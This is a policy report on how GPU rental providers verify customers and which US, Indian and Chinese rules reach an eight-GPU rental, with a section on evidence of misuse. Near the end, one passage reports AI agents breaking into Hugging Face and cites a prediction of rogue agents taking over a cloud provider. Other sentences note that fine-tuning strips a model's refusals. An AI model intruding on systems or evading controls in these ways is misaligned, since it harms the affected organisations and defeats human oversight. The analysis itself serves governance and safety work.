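| Confirmed email | Required before renting (undated) | Required at sign-up (undated) | Not stated | Valid address required, confirmation not stated (March 2026) | Not stated |
| Phone | May collect a number, check not stated (June 2025) | May collect a number, check not stated (August 2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
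| Payment method | Prepaid credit, by card or cryptocurrency (undated) | Prepaid credit, by card or cryptocurrency; invoices for large business purchases (undated) | Major credit card (undated) | Card, bank transfer or another approved method (March 2026) | Card or, in some countries, bank account (undated) |
| Government identity document | Not stated for renters; hosts must verify their identity (undated) | KYC check where required before a first cryptocurrency payment; otherwise not stated (undated) | Not stated | Not stated | Photo ID in rare cases after suspicious activity (undated) |
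| Sanctions or country screening | Not stated | Customer's declaration (March 2026) | Purchases only from listed countries (undated) | Customer's declaration (March 2026) | Not stated |
| Spending or GPU limits | Not stated | $80 an hour by default (undated) | Not stated | Individual quotas (March 2026) | GPU quotas, increased on request (undated) |
| Permitted-use rules | Separate terms of use (June 2025) | Terms of service (March 2026) | No cryptocurrency mining (undated) | Acceptable use policy (March 2026) | Not stated |

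According to RunPod's *Deploy your first Pod*, a new customer confirms an email address, can add two-factor authentication, and then picks a machine. The site asks for a payment method at the end if the account has none. RunPod offers one to eight GPUs in a single rental.

A new RunPod account can spend up to $80 an hour across all its machines, according to RunPod's *Billing overview*. RunPod describes the limit as protection against accidental charges and raises it automatically as the account builds a history. At typical marketplace prices in mid-November, eight H200s cost about $37 an hour and eight B300s about $85. New customers who wanted to run Kimi K3 on B300s at that price would have had to ask RunPod's support staff for a higher limit and explain what they needed it for, even though RunPod didn't design the limit as an identity check.

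Lambda is stricter about payment. It rejects debit and prepaid cards, flags purchases made through a VPN as suspicious, and accepts purchases only from listed countries. An older Lambda help page says customers can't launch a machine without a billing address. These checks concern the card and where the purchase comes from, so they only indirectly indicate who the customer is.

RunPod and Nebius require customers to declare that they aren't subject to sanctions. Under RunPod's terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*, customers declare that they aren't on a sanctions list, in an embargoed place such as Iran or North Korea, or acting for a sanctioned person. Nebius' declaration also covers nationality and ownership. A false declaration gives the provider grounds to suspend the account, but the provider has to discover that it is false. Both companies may also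 check customers' names against sanctions lists, although neither the quoted clause nor Nebius' warranties describe such a check.

Nebius' agreement also requires customers to give accurate and complete details and report changes within seven days, and anyone who signs for a company must have the authority to do so. Nebius can suspend an account it suspects is fraudulent, and can restrict access while it investigates. It sets each customer's quota according to how much the customer orders and uses.

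Large contracts identify the customer more clearly. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI begins with OpenAI's full legal name and address, and both companies signed it. A company making a deal that large would ordinarily also check the other side's finances. Like Nebius, CoreWeave holds customers responsible for their users. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* makes them responsible for violations by anyone using their account, even without permission. The policy dates from September 2021, more than three years before DeepSeek V3 came out.

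Google Cloud may ask for a photo ID and a card or bank statement if it sees suspicious activity in a billing account, according to its *Verify Your Payment Information*. This is to confirm that the account's owner is allowed to use the payment method. The account stays active during the check, but Google may suspend it if the customer misses the deadline for sending the documents. Ordinary customers can pay by card or, in some countries, from a bank account, according to Google Cloud's *Add, remove, or update a payment method*.

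A Google Cloud customer also needs enough GPU quota. Interruptible H100s count against both a regional quota and a worldwide quota for all GPUs, so a customer renting eight needs a quota of at least eight in each. SkyPilot is a tool for running jobs on several clouds, and its *Requesting Quota Increase* describes a similar request at Oracle, in which the customer specifies a region and a number of GPUs and submits a form. This lets Oracle review the account before it provides an expensive machine, although the published steps don't include submitting an identity document.

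### Why Vast.ai verifies hosts

Vast.ai's hosting page, *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, instructs new hosts to "complete identity verification" before they sign a hosting agreement and list their machines. Renters confirm an email address and add at least $5 of credit when they sign up, but the process has no equivalent identity check.

The page doesn't list the documents hosts must provide. It also doesn't explain the difference, but there are two plausible reasons for it. Vast.ai pays hosts, which can create tax and accounting duties, while renters pay Vast.ai. Renters also have to trust hosts with their data, often without knowing who the hosts are, so they depend on Vast.ai to know the hosts' identities.

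Vast.ai therefore already has some way of verifying identities, but extending it to renters would be a much bigger task, because the hosting page describes "hundreds of hosts" and more than 120,000 customers.

### Why providers concentrate on payment

The reasons providers publish for verifying identity are mostly commercial. Vultr mentions automated abuse, fraud and spam, and DigitalOcean mentions spammers and bots. The hosting company Database Mart also verifies accounts to comply with regulations and meet its payment providers' requirements. None of these reasons concerns what a customer might do with an AI model.

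A provider's billing system affects how much it can lose. RunPod and Vast.ai take payment in advance and stop a customer's machines when the credit runs out, though Vast.ai lets established customers go slightly below zero, by an amount that grows with their average daily spending. Lambda invoices weekly, so a customer who ran eight B200s all week at November's median rent would owe about $10,700 by the end. This probably helps explain why Lambda is stricter about cards than the two prepaid services.

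Prepayment doesn't remove the risk of fraud, because a card issuer can still reverse a charge that the cardholder disputes, and the provider can't take back the GPU time. Checks on the card protect against this loss more directly than a passport scan would, since a person with a genuine passport can still dispute a charge.

Identity checks also slow down signup. RunPod promises that new customers can run code on a remote GPU "in minutes", and lets them start with as little as $10. If a check took a day, some customers would go to a competitor. Reviewing documents by hand could also cost more than the provider earned from a small sale. Providers don't give these reasons in their documents, but the reasons follow from how the companies sell their services.

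SemiAnalysis' tests showed that these companies sometimes fail to protect the customer data they already have, and storing copies of passports would create another security risk. Providers in the United States, where Vast.ai, RunPod and Lambda are based, have had no general legal duty to check a renter's identity documents. A company that introduced a strict check on its own would bear a cost that its competitors did not.

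### Screening that customers may not see

A customer may face more checks than a provider's sign-up guide describes, and payment companies run some of these checks. RunPod's *Manage Payment Card Declines* warns that card processors tend to apply stricter standards to international payments, so two people who follow the same instructions can get different results.

Vast.ai's privacy policy allows it to compare accounts to find people who use several names, keep a history of changed details for fraud investigations, and give personal information to law enforcement. RunPod's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists data brokers and public records among its possible sources of personal data, and fraud prevention among its uses of that data. The policies permit these practices but don't show how often the companies use them or whether a person reviews the results.

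Some providers disclose extra checks. Latitude.sh may ask a customer to verify a phone number and, in rare cases, reviews an account by hand. Alibaba Cloud asks for identity documents when it considers an order risky. A renter at any of the five providers in the table could face a similar request, even where the table has "not stated". The providers' help pages and policies don't include figures on how many new accounts each provider questions or rejects, so they don't show how common these requests are.

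RunPod's privacy policy states that the company "may require government identification" to verify the identity of people who make requests about their personal data, such as asking for a copy of it. ConductAtlas' *Identity Verification Methods Permitted* quotes this clause, which doesn't apply to renting a GPU. Elsewhere in the policy, users agree not to provide government identification numbers as part of their use of the service. That sentence is in a passage about content users upload, so it doesn't rule out a separate identity check by RunPod or a payment company.

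### Changes in 2026

The available records show no move by providers during 2026 towards routinely asking renters for identity documents. RunPod's terms are the best documented. ConductAtlas' *RunPod Terms of Service* had captured six versions by October and highlighted two changes, both to the company's postal address. ConductAtlas also recorded a revision in May that removed marketing text about referral bonuses and added no new obligations. Its summaries are computer-generated, so they could miss small wording changes.

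Lambda changed the countries it serves. An apparently older copy of its *Managing billing* lists Saudi Arabia and the European Union except Romania. The current list drops Saudi Arabia, adds Norway, Puerto Rico and Turkey, and excludes Lithuania instead of Romania. The older copy mentions a new billing system introduced in October 2025, so Lambda must have changed the list after that, possibly in 2026. Lambda could use the new system to ask existing customers for missing billing details, but it doesn't mention identity documents among them.

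Vast.ai now requires renters to confirm an email address before they can rent a machine. It may have added this rule after writing an older guide, *QuickStart*, which tells renters to choose a username and password and add credit but doesn't mention confirming an email address. The guide is undated, so any change could have come before 2026. Vast.ai could also have had the rule all along and left it out of the guide.

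## What customer-identification rules require and where an eight-GPU rental falls

No US rule in force in early December 2026 appears to require a cloud company to verify the identity of someone who rents eight GPUs to run a model. The Commerce Department proposed requiring this for foreign customers in January 2024 but does not appear to have finalised the rule. An export rule that took effect in November 2026 makes some data centres abroad identify their customers, but its licence requirement starts at roughly 95 H100 nodes. India and China have identification rules with no minimum size.

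### The 2021 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 in response to foreign hackers who rent US servers, launch attacks from them and move on before investigators can trace them. The order directed the Commerce Department to write regulations requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign customers. IaaS is the rental of computing, storage or networking on which customers run software of their choice. The order put no duty on providers until Commerce had written those regulations.

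A rented GPU node fits the order's definition of IaaS because the renter installs the serving software and picks the model. The definition has no minimum size and includes free trials. Someone who rents a node to run Kimi K3 would therefore fall under the order's rules. Someone who buys K3 tokens from a hosting company probably wouldn't, because the company has already chosen the software.

### The identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024

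Commerce published its draft regulations on 29 January 2024. Each US provider would have needed a written "customer identification program" and would have had to collect, for every foreign customer:

- a name and address
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet (IP) addresses from which the customer used the account, with times

The provider would then have had to verify the customer's identity, using documents or other evidence, and decide in advance what to do when it couldn't. Commerce let each company choose its method and match its checks to the risk. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed and certify their identification programs to Commerce every year. A provider could have avoided the identification duties by persuading Commerce that it had an adequate program to deter abuse.

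Lambda's test charge to a new card would have supplied one item on the list, the means of payment, but would not have been enough by itself. Someone who signed up from abroad with only a confirmed email address and cryptocurrency would have had to provide much more.

American customers would have faced fewer checks. The provider would have had to ask every new customer for some information to establish whether they were a US person, but it would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers only.

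If Commerce had adopted this part of the proposal, the rule would have applied to a foreign customer's eight-GPU rental from the first day, whatever the customer used the machine for. No other US text in this section would apply as clearly to such a rental.

### The reports on large training runs

The 2024 proposal also contained a reporting duty from a different order, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. That order required Commerce to make US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal gave providers 15 days to report such a transaction.

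Executive Order 14110's initial definition required training that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, on a cluster with fast links between its machines and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Commerce could change these numbers.

An eight-H100 node is nowhere near either limit. One H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the node performs about 7.9 × 10^15:

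10^26 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15 per second) = 1.26 × 10^10 seconds, or about 400 years

At November's median rent, those 400 years would cost about $110 million. 8-bit arithmetic would halve the time, and eight B300s using it would need about 88 years. Real training runs well below full speed, so these times are underestimates. To finish within 90 days, a developer would need about 13,000 H100s at full speed. The condition on cluster speed is even stricter, since 10^20 operations per second is the combined speed of about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

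Running a model wouldn't have counted, and it takes far less computation than training one. DeepSeek V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token. In SemiAnalysis's test of R1 at 50 tokens per second for each user, eight H200s processed about 7,900 tokens per second, counting both input and output. At that rate, a node would take more than 5,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

Even training DeepSeek V3 would not have required a report. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total was roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 3% of the limit.

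### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the instruction to require training reports but left in place the 2021 order, which is the basis for the identity checks. Commerce could therefore still adopt those checks without a new executive order.

Commerce does not appear to have finalised the rule by December 2026. A proposed rule isn't binding, so providers have never had to comply with either half of it. Commerce might want new comments before finalising the draft, which is almost three years old and which it wrote partly to carry out an order that has since been revoked.

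### Who the provider is when a marketplace rents out someone else's machine

The 2021 order defines a US provider as any US person who offers an IaaS product. This definition is easy to apply to Lambda, which rents out GPUs under its own name. On Vast.ai, either the platform or the host that owns the machine could count as the provider.

It makes more sense to count the platform, rather than the host, as the provider. The platform is a US company, deals with the renter directly, and holds most of the information that the proposal would have made providers collect. A host usually doesn't know who is renting and couldn't verify their identity. If every US host also counted as a provider, someone renting out a single gaming card at home would have needed a written identification program and an annual certificate.

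Vast.ai could reply that it is only a broker. The proposal has no separate category for marketplaces, so Commerce would have had to settle the question in a final rule or guidance.

The proposal also covered foreign resellers, meaning foreign companies that open an account with a US provider and resell what they rent. A foreign company that rented a US cluster and sublet part of it, as some customers did during the spring shortage, would fit this description. SemiAnalysis' testers rented a machine in the Czech Republic through Vast.ai, and its host would fall outside the description if the host owned the machine.

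Who counts as the provider also depends on which law applies. Under the November 2026 export rule, the duty to obtain a licence can fall on the owner or operator of the data centre, or on whoever else makes the transfer. On a marketplace, that duty seems to fall on the host and its data centre rather than on the website.

### Why researchers aimed identity checks at the largest users

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out one of the first detailed schemes for identifying cloud customers. The idea comes from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) checks help to detect money laundering. The US government would work with cloud companies to set a threshold of computing power. The companies would then identify customers who exceeded it, keep records and report any who appeared to be high-risk.

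The proposed threshold would be high enough to cover only developers of the most advanced models. Very few customers train at that scale, so the checks would cost little and affect few people's privacy. The government would also get early warning of a sudden advance in what AI can do. The threshold would change as chips and training methods improved.

Egan and Heim also wanted to close a gap in export controls. A government that blocks the sale of chips to a company can't stop that company from renting the same chips abroad. Controls on rental can also be more precise than controls on sales, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time, while a seller can't control a chip after it leaves the factory.

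Heim and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They proposed that cloud companies secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules against violators. They argued that, without reading a customer's data, a provider can estimate how much computation the customer has used and whether the work is large-scale training or inference (running a trained model). The provider would already have most of the information it needs.

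A provider can rule out frontier training on a single node from the invoice, without inspecting the workload. Eight H100s running at full speed for a month perform about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/4,800 of the 10^26 limit. But the provider can't tell from the invoice what a downloaded model is writing.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a similar focus. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to ask about the customer's business purpose. The bill used the same 10^20 operations per second to define a cluster and, initially, the same 10^26 operations to define a covered model. Training the model also had to cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

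None of these three schemes would cover an eight-GPU rental. They were designed to identify people who build the most capable models, and their thresholds measure training, which a renter skips by downloading a model that is already trained.

### The November 2026 export rule

For years, US export controls restricted the shipment of advanced chips but not their rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. As a result, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, a data centre could give remote access to customers in places to which shipping the chips required a licence.

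The new rule narrows that freedom. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the rule is "interim final", companies must comply with it during the comment period.

The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Group D:5 country, meaning one under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely.

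The Commerce restrictions on AI chips take into account where a customer is headquartered, so they can cover a data centre in Malaysia that serves a Beijing company (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes them more narrowly, as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries.

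A licence can also become necessary after the chips are delivered. If a foreign data centre buys GPUs for European customers and later rents a large number to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or another party to the change then needs a licence. Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Reviewers will consider applications case by case.

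The rule covers running a model as well as training one. The only type of work it exempts is commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. TMTPost (钛媒体) points out that generative AI is not exempt for either training or inference. In this respect the rule is broader than the 2024 reporting proposal, although its size threshold still excludes a single node.

### How far one node is from the export threshold

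"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Eight H100s total about 126,600, or 1.1% of the threshold.

The table gives the same calculation for other nodes, based on the makers' published speeds. Where a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the table uses the highest. The last column is the hourly rent for that many nodes at the median advertised rates of early November.

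| Node | TPP per GPU | One node as a share of the threshold | Nodes needed to pass it | Hourly rent for that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×H100 | 15,800 | 1.1% | 95 | $2,980 |
| 8×H200 | 15,800 | 1.1% | 95 | $3,500 |
| 8×MI300X | 20,900 | 1.4% | 72 | $1,680 |
| 8×B200 | 36,000 | 2.4% | 42 | $2,680 |
| 8×B300 | 54,000 | 3.6% | 28 | $2,090 |

Ninety-five H100 nodes contain 760 GPUs, close to 钛媒体's figure of about 750. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it differs only in memory, which TPP doesn't include. Memory determines whether a full-size model fits, so TPP is a poor guide to what a renter can run. Eight H200s can hold DeepSeek V3 and eight H100s can't, but they count equally towards the limit.

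TPP measures computing capacity at one moment, while the 10^26 limit measured total computation. A company could therefore pass the export threshold by renting 95 nodes for an afternoon, but not by renting 50 nodes for ten years.

A cluster below the threshold can still train and serve large models. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, according to DeepSeek's technical report, on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. At the same speed per GPU, a cluster just under the limit could repeat the run in about five months. A cluster of 94 H200 nodes could serve R1 to about 1,600 users at once, at 50 tokens per second each. 钛媒体 expects inference and small training runs below the threshold to continue, but considers the limit low for leading developers, who need tens of thousands of chips.

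### Why a small rental can still count

A single node never exceeds the threshold, but it may count towards a total that does. The law firms describe that total differently. Morrison Foerster writes of computing power supplied to "companies", while Wiley's alert refers to "an entity". If the limit applies to all such customers together, 95 Chinese start-ups with one H100 node each in the same Malaysian data centre would exceed it, but if it applies to each customer separately, each start-up would be far below it.

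Operators have reason to plan for the stricter reading. The rule also counts "linked" data centres together, meaning sites connected so that they share work and data as one system. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider whether BIS might count those sites as one, and whether to keep the machines that serve embargoed-country customers separate from the rest.

To keep count, a data centre has to know who owns its customers. BIS requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to do "robust due diligence", which includes checking for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This is the closest the rule comes to a KYC duty for small customers. A cautious operator in Singapore might ask every business customer about its parent company, even one renting a single node for a day.

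However, an operator could meet this requirement with company registers and ownership declarations, without checking any individual's passport. 钛媒体 expects the cost of such checks to favour large providers with compliance staff over small brokers. It also cautions that there are no enforcement cases yet to show how strictly BIS will add up linked sites or review licences.

### Individuals and data centres inside the United States

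The rule applies to computing power supplied "to or for" companies with headquarters in the listed places. Because an individual has no headquarters, a Chinese citizen who rents a node in Singapore for a private project appears to be outside section 744.24, however large the rental. If the same person rents it for an employer in Beijing, the rule covers the rental because of the words "or for". The rule also covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, because of its parent.

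The wording alone doesn't make clear whether the rule covers data centres in the United States. Its introduction refers to "overseas data centers", but its description of the new control refers to "data centers, wherever located". The licence requirement largely resolves this: it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover moving a chip from a US warehouse to a data centre in Ohio.

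The rule's stated purpose fits that reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule targets remote computing through data centres "in third countries". Nanos, Patel and Sherman wrote on 4 December in *No Red Flags* (2026) that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If a company can do that with a whole data centre, section 744.24 does not prevent it from renting one node there.

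The rule also adds licence requirements for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the US. Someone in Brazil who rents a node in Texas doesn't need a licence under this provision, because they don't receive a chip.

### Older export controls and sanctions

Guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in May 2026 confirmed that advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China need a licence in all destinations outside the United States, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. The requirement covers the delivery of hardware, so it doesn't apply to rentals.

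Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that data centres taking on new clients should also consider a BIS policy statement of 13 May 2025. Under the statement, a provider may need a licence if it knows that a customer from an arms-embargoed country will use its chips to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement sets no size threshold, but it concerns training, so a renter who only runs a published model falls outside it.

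A more direct screening duty applies to some cloud companies in China that receive US chips. When BIS began to consider applications to export certain chips there case by case, it made KYC screening a condition of approval. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the exporter must require the final recipient to vet its customers, so that nobody on a US restricted list or with ties to a foreign military gains remote access. This screening could apply to someone who rents eight GPUs from a Chinese cloud company with licensed chips. A company that rents out the same chips in Virginia faces no such condition.

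Sanctions apply to rentals of every size. US companies may not provide services to people on the Treasury Department's sanctions list or, with some exceptions, to customers in places such as Iran and North Korea. A provider can be liable even if it didn't know who the customer was. This gives providers a reason to check customers' names against the list, but the law doesn't require a particular identity check. RunPod and Nebius, for example, ask customers for a declaration.

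### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would give BIS clearer power over rentals. It would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

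"Foreign persons" covers more than the companies in section 744.24 and can include individuals. The bill also covers access to an item, so a rule under it would not have to depend on a shipment of chips and could apply to machines inside the United States. If the bill passed, BIS would have to write rules before Lambda or Vast.ai had to verify anyone under it, and BIS could again choose a threshold far above eight GPUs.

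The bill was still not law on 4 December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among upcoming legislation. It needed to pass the Senate, where two Republicans and two Democrats have introduced a matching bill, S. 3519, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The firm advises companies to expect more customer verification and record-keeping, especially for customers with possible ties to China.

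The Cloud Security Act, from June 2026, relies on voluntary reporting, so it would not require a provider to identify the renter of a node. A company that took part might still collect more information than it does now.

### India's rules for cloud customers

India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued a set of directions in April 2022 that have no size threshold. Data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual servers and virtual private networks (VPNs) must record each customer's:

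- validated name, address and contact numbers
- period of hire
- assigned IP addresses
- email address, IP address and time at registration
- purpose in hiring the service
- ownership pattern

Providers must keep these details for at least five years after the customer leaves. The directions apply equally to GPU nodes and small web servers, and to running models and training them. They are also unusual in requiring a stated purpose, although providers have no easy way to check whether it is true.

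According to CERT-In's FAQ, the directions also apply to companies that serve users in India without an office there. On that reading, a US provider that rents eight H200s to someone in Mumbai should hold a validated name and address for that customer. Vast.ai, RunPod and Lambda do not collect a purpose of hire or an ownership pattern in the standard sign-up steps described in the previous section. They may collect these details from Indian customers at another stage, or they may not consider themselves covered.

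The directions are hard to enforce abroad. When they were due to take effect, several VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their physical servers from India and kept serving Indian customers from elsewhere. A GPU marketplace could do the same.

### China's real-name rules

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies that provide network access and certain other services to obtain users' true identity information and to refuse service to anyone who doesn't supply it. The country's law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, extends this requirement to listed services, including server hosting and cloud services.

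China's rules also have no minimum size, so they cover an eight-GPU rental from a provider in mainland China. They apply to Chinese citizens as well as foreigners, whereas under the 2024 US proposal providers would have verified only foreigners.

China's rules require identification of anyone who rents from a Chinese provider, at any scale, and the new US export rule restricts large-scale use of foreign data centres by Chinese companies. Neither covers a private person in China who rents a single node in the United States, and neither stops people in China from renting through a foreign website that doesn't ask for a name, although payment and network restrictions may make this harder.

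### The four gaps

The table compares the rules and proposals by the four conditions that decide whether they reach an eight-GPU rental.

| Text | Size | Activity | Customer | Provider | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce identity checks (2024) | Any | Any | Foreign persons | US providers and their foreign resellers | Proposed |
| Commerce training reports (2024) | 10^26 operations in the 2023 order | Training | Foreign persons | US providers and their foreign resellers | Proposed; underlying order revoked |
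| Section 744.24 | Over 12,000,000 TPP | Any except commercial recommender systems | Companies from Group D:5 or Macau | Data centres outside the US | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Left to BIS | Left to BIS | Foreign persons | Left to BIS | Passed the House only |
| CERT-In directions (2022) | Any | Any | Any | Providers serving users in India | In force |
| China's real-name rules | Any | Any | Any | Providers in mainland China | In force |

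Lowering the size threshold would close this gap only for customers the rule already covers. If BIS cut the limit in section 744.24 from 12,000,000 to 100,000, one H100 node would exceed it, but a private individual or a company from Brazil could still rent that node freely. A threshold also works only if someone adds up each customer's total. A customer who rents ten nodes from each of ten providers has 100 nodes, but no provider can see more than a tenth of them. Section 744.24 counts linked data centres together, but not unconnected ones that share a customer.

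Rules about training don't cover people who use a model someone else has trained, or most changes to a published model. Fine-tuning DeepSeek V3 on a billion tokens would take about 2 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/400,000 of the 10^26 limit, and removing a model's trained refusals can take far fewer. A rule that covered inference, as section 744.24 does, would avoid this problem, but a provider can observe the amount of inference more easily than its purpose.

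The US texts apply mainly to foreign customers, and the export rule mainly to companies from particular countries. None of them covers an American who rents a node to commit a crime, though ordinary criminal law still applies. Foreign customers can also avoid the checks by renting through a US company or claiming to be American. Commerce's proposal would have required providers to establish which customers were foreign, so its effect would have depended on how thoroughly they checked.

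**Provider.** A duty on US companies doesn't bind a foreign cloud with its own machines, even if every GPU in them is an American design. Export controls can reach such a company through its chip supply, as section 744.24 does, but this is less effective against a domestic provider that has already bought its GPUs. A US marketplace can list a node that belongs to a host in one country, sits in a data centre in a second and serves a renter in a third. Under each text in the table, a different party would be responsible for knowing the renter's name.

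## What evidence there is that checking small customers would reduce misuse

The evidence that identity checks on small cloud customers would reduce misuse is mostly indirect. When the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed checks on foreign customers, it estimated the costs but lacked the data to put a value on the benefits. A presidential advisory committee had already concluded, also without a rigorous study, that such checks were unlikely to help. The closest measurements come from domain-name registration and banking. Criminals have misused both rented servers and open models, but none of the cases below involves a full-size open model on a rented node.

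### Documented misuse of rented servers and open models

Criminals often use ordinary rented servers. In November 2025, nine security agencies from six countries reported a marked increase in the use of "bulletproof" hosting companies, which knowingly rent servers to criminals and don't cooperate with complaints or court orders. According to their joint guidance, CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), these companies increasingly resell capacity leased or stolen from legitimate cloud providers, which may not know. Criminals use the servers for ransomware, phishing and extortion. The guidance doesn't mention AI models.

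Funnull, a company based in the Philippines, is one example of such reselling. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in May 2025 for buying internet addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and selling them to the operators of investment-scam websites. The Treasury linked it to more than $200 million in losses reported by American victims.

Attackers have also used open models. In July 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency team described malware called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to a Russian state hacking group. The malware sent requests to an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, and the model wrote commands to collect information from the infected computer. The attackers used the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so they didn't need to rent a GPU. If they had rented, a single H100 would have been enough to run the model.

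A second case is ransomware that the security company ESET reported in August 2025. It used a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI to write its attack code, but turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University. It showed that the technique could work, but not that criminals were using it.

The best-known AI-assisted attack of 2025 used a closed model. In November of that year, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic detected the activity on its own service, closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations. A similar group might be able to run such a campaign with an open model on a rented node, where no model company would be monitoring it, but this is conjecture.

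An identity check at sign-up wouldn't have stopped the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the attackers were AI agents at OpenAI, not customers who had signed up. It also wouldn't stop the attack Ilya Sutskever predicts, in which rogue agents take over a neocloud.

The lack of known cases of misuse on rented nodes is only weak evidence that such misuse is rare. The rental company normally can't see the prompts, and a victim sees the attack but not the model that helped write it. Investigators could therefore solve the crime without learning that a model on a rented node was involved.

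### What a rented node offers a misuser

Rented nodes attract misusers mainly because no hosting company can filter or log their use, even if the customer removes the model's trained refusals. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes a less intrusive way for hosted services to filter and log use, in which software keeps and inspects a customer's logs only when a precise filter detects a particular kind of misuse. On a rented node, the customer would have to install such a filter and could remove it.

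Many of the controls that researchers have proposed for running models are limited when the renter deploys the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 such controls and found that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. But this readiness assumes that the company deploying the model cooperates and that the user has no more than moderate capabilities. A malicious renter breaks the first assumption because the renter is also the deployer. The paper also found that fine-tuning can remove controls inside a model, while controls outside it may survive. The renter's account with the cloud company is one of those outside controls, which is an argument for knowing who holds it.

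Renting a node also has disadvantages for a misuser, including the price, the skill needed to set it up and the payment record it usually leaves. Many harmful tasks don't need a full-size model. A node therefore appeals most to someone who needs a very capable model for a long, private task, and probably few misusers do.

A provider would have trouble telling from usage which small customers are misusing its nodes. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* discusses software that looks for unusual amounts of computation, for example from someone searching code for vulnerabilities, but expresses doubt that such work would stand out. A company testing its own software could produce the same pattern on a single node.

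### What identity checks could achieve

Identity checks could deter people who fear being caught, because someone who has shown a passport knows that the provider can link them to the machine. This should matter most to people acting alone who have a job or reputation to lose, and least to government hackers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) says checks would be a "mere inconvenience" for government hackers.

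Checks could also help investigators after an attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes attackers who set up a server, use it and abandon the account before anyone can investigate. A verified name gives investigators a lead even after the account is abandoned. But if the attacker used a stolen identity, the name may lead investigators to an innocent person.

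Sanctions screening would work better too. The declarations RunPod and Nebius use catch only people who answer honestly, and searching the Treasury's list for a name the customer typed also relies on the customer's honesty. With a verified name and date of birth, a provider could find more real matches and wrongly refuse fewer people who share a name with someone on the list. However, the details Commerce proposed to require didn't include a date of birth.

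The growing capability of open models strengthens the case for all three uses. Most public arguments about these checks date from 2023 and early 2024, before DeepSeek V3 came out, when the main concern was foreign hackers launching attacks from US servers. A rented node can now also run a model that helps plan an attack or write the code for it. Each new open model makes the same rental more useful for misuse, and the model's developer can't recall the weights.

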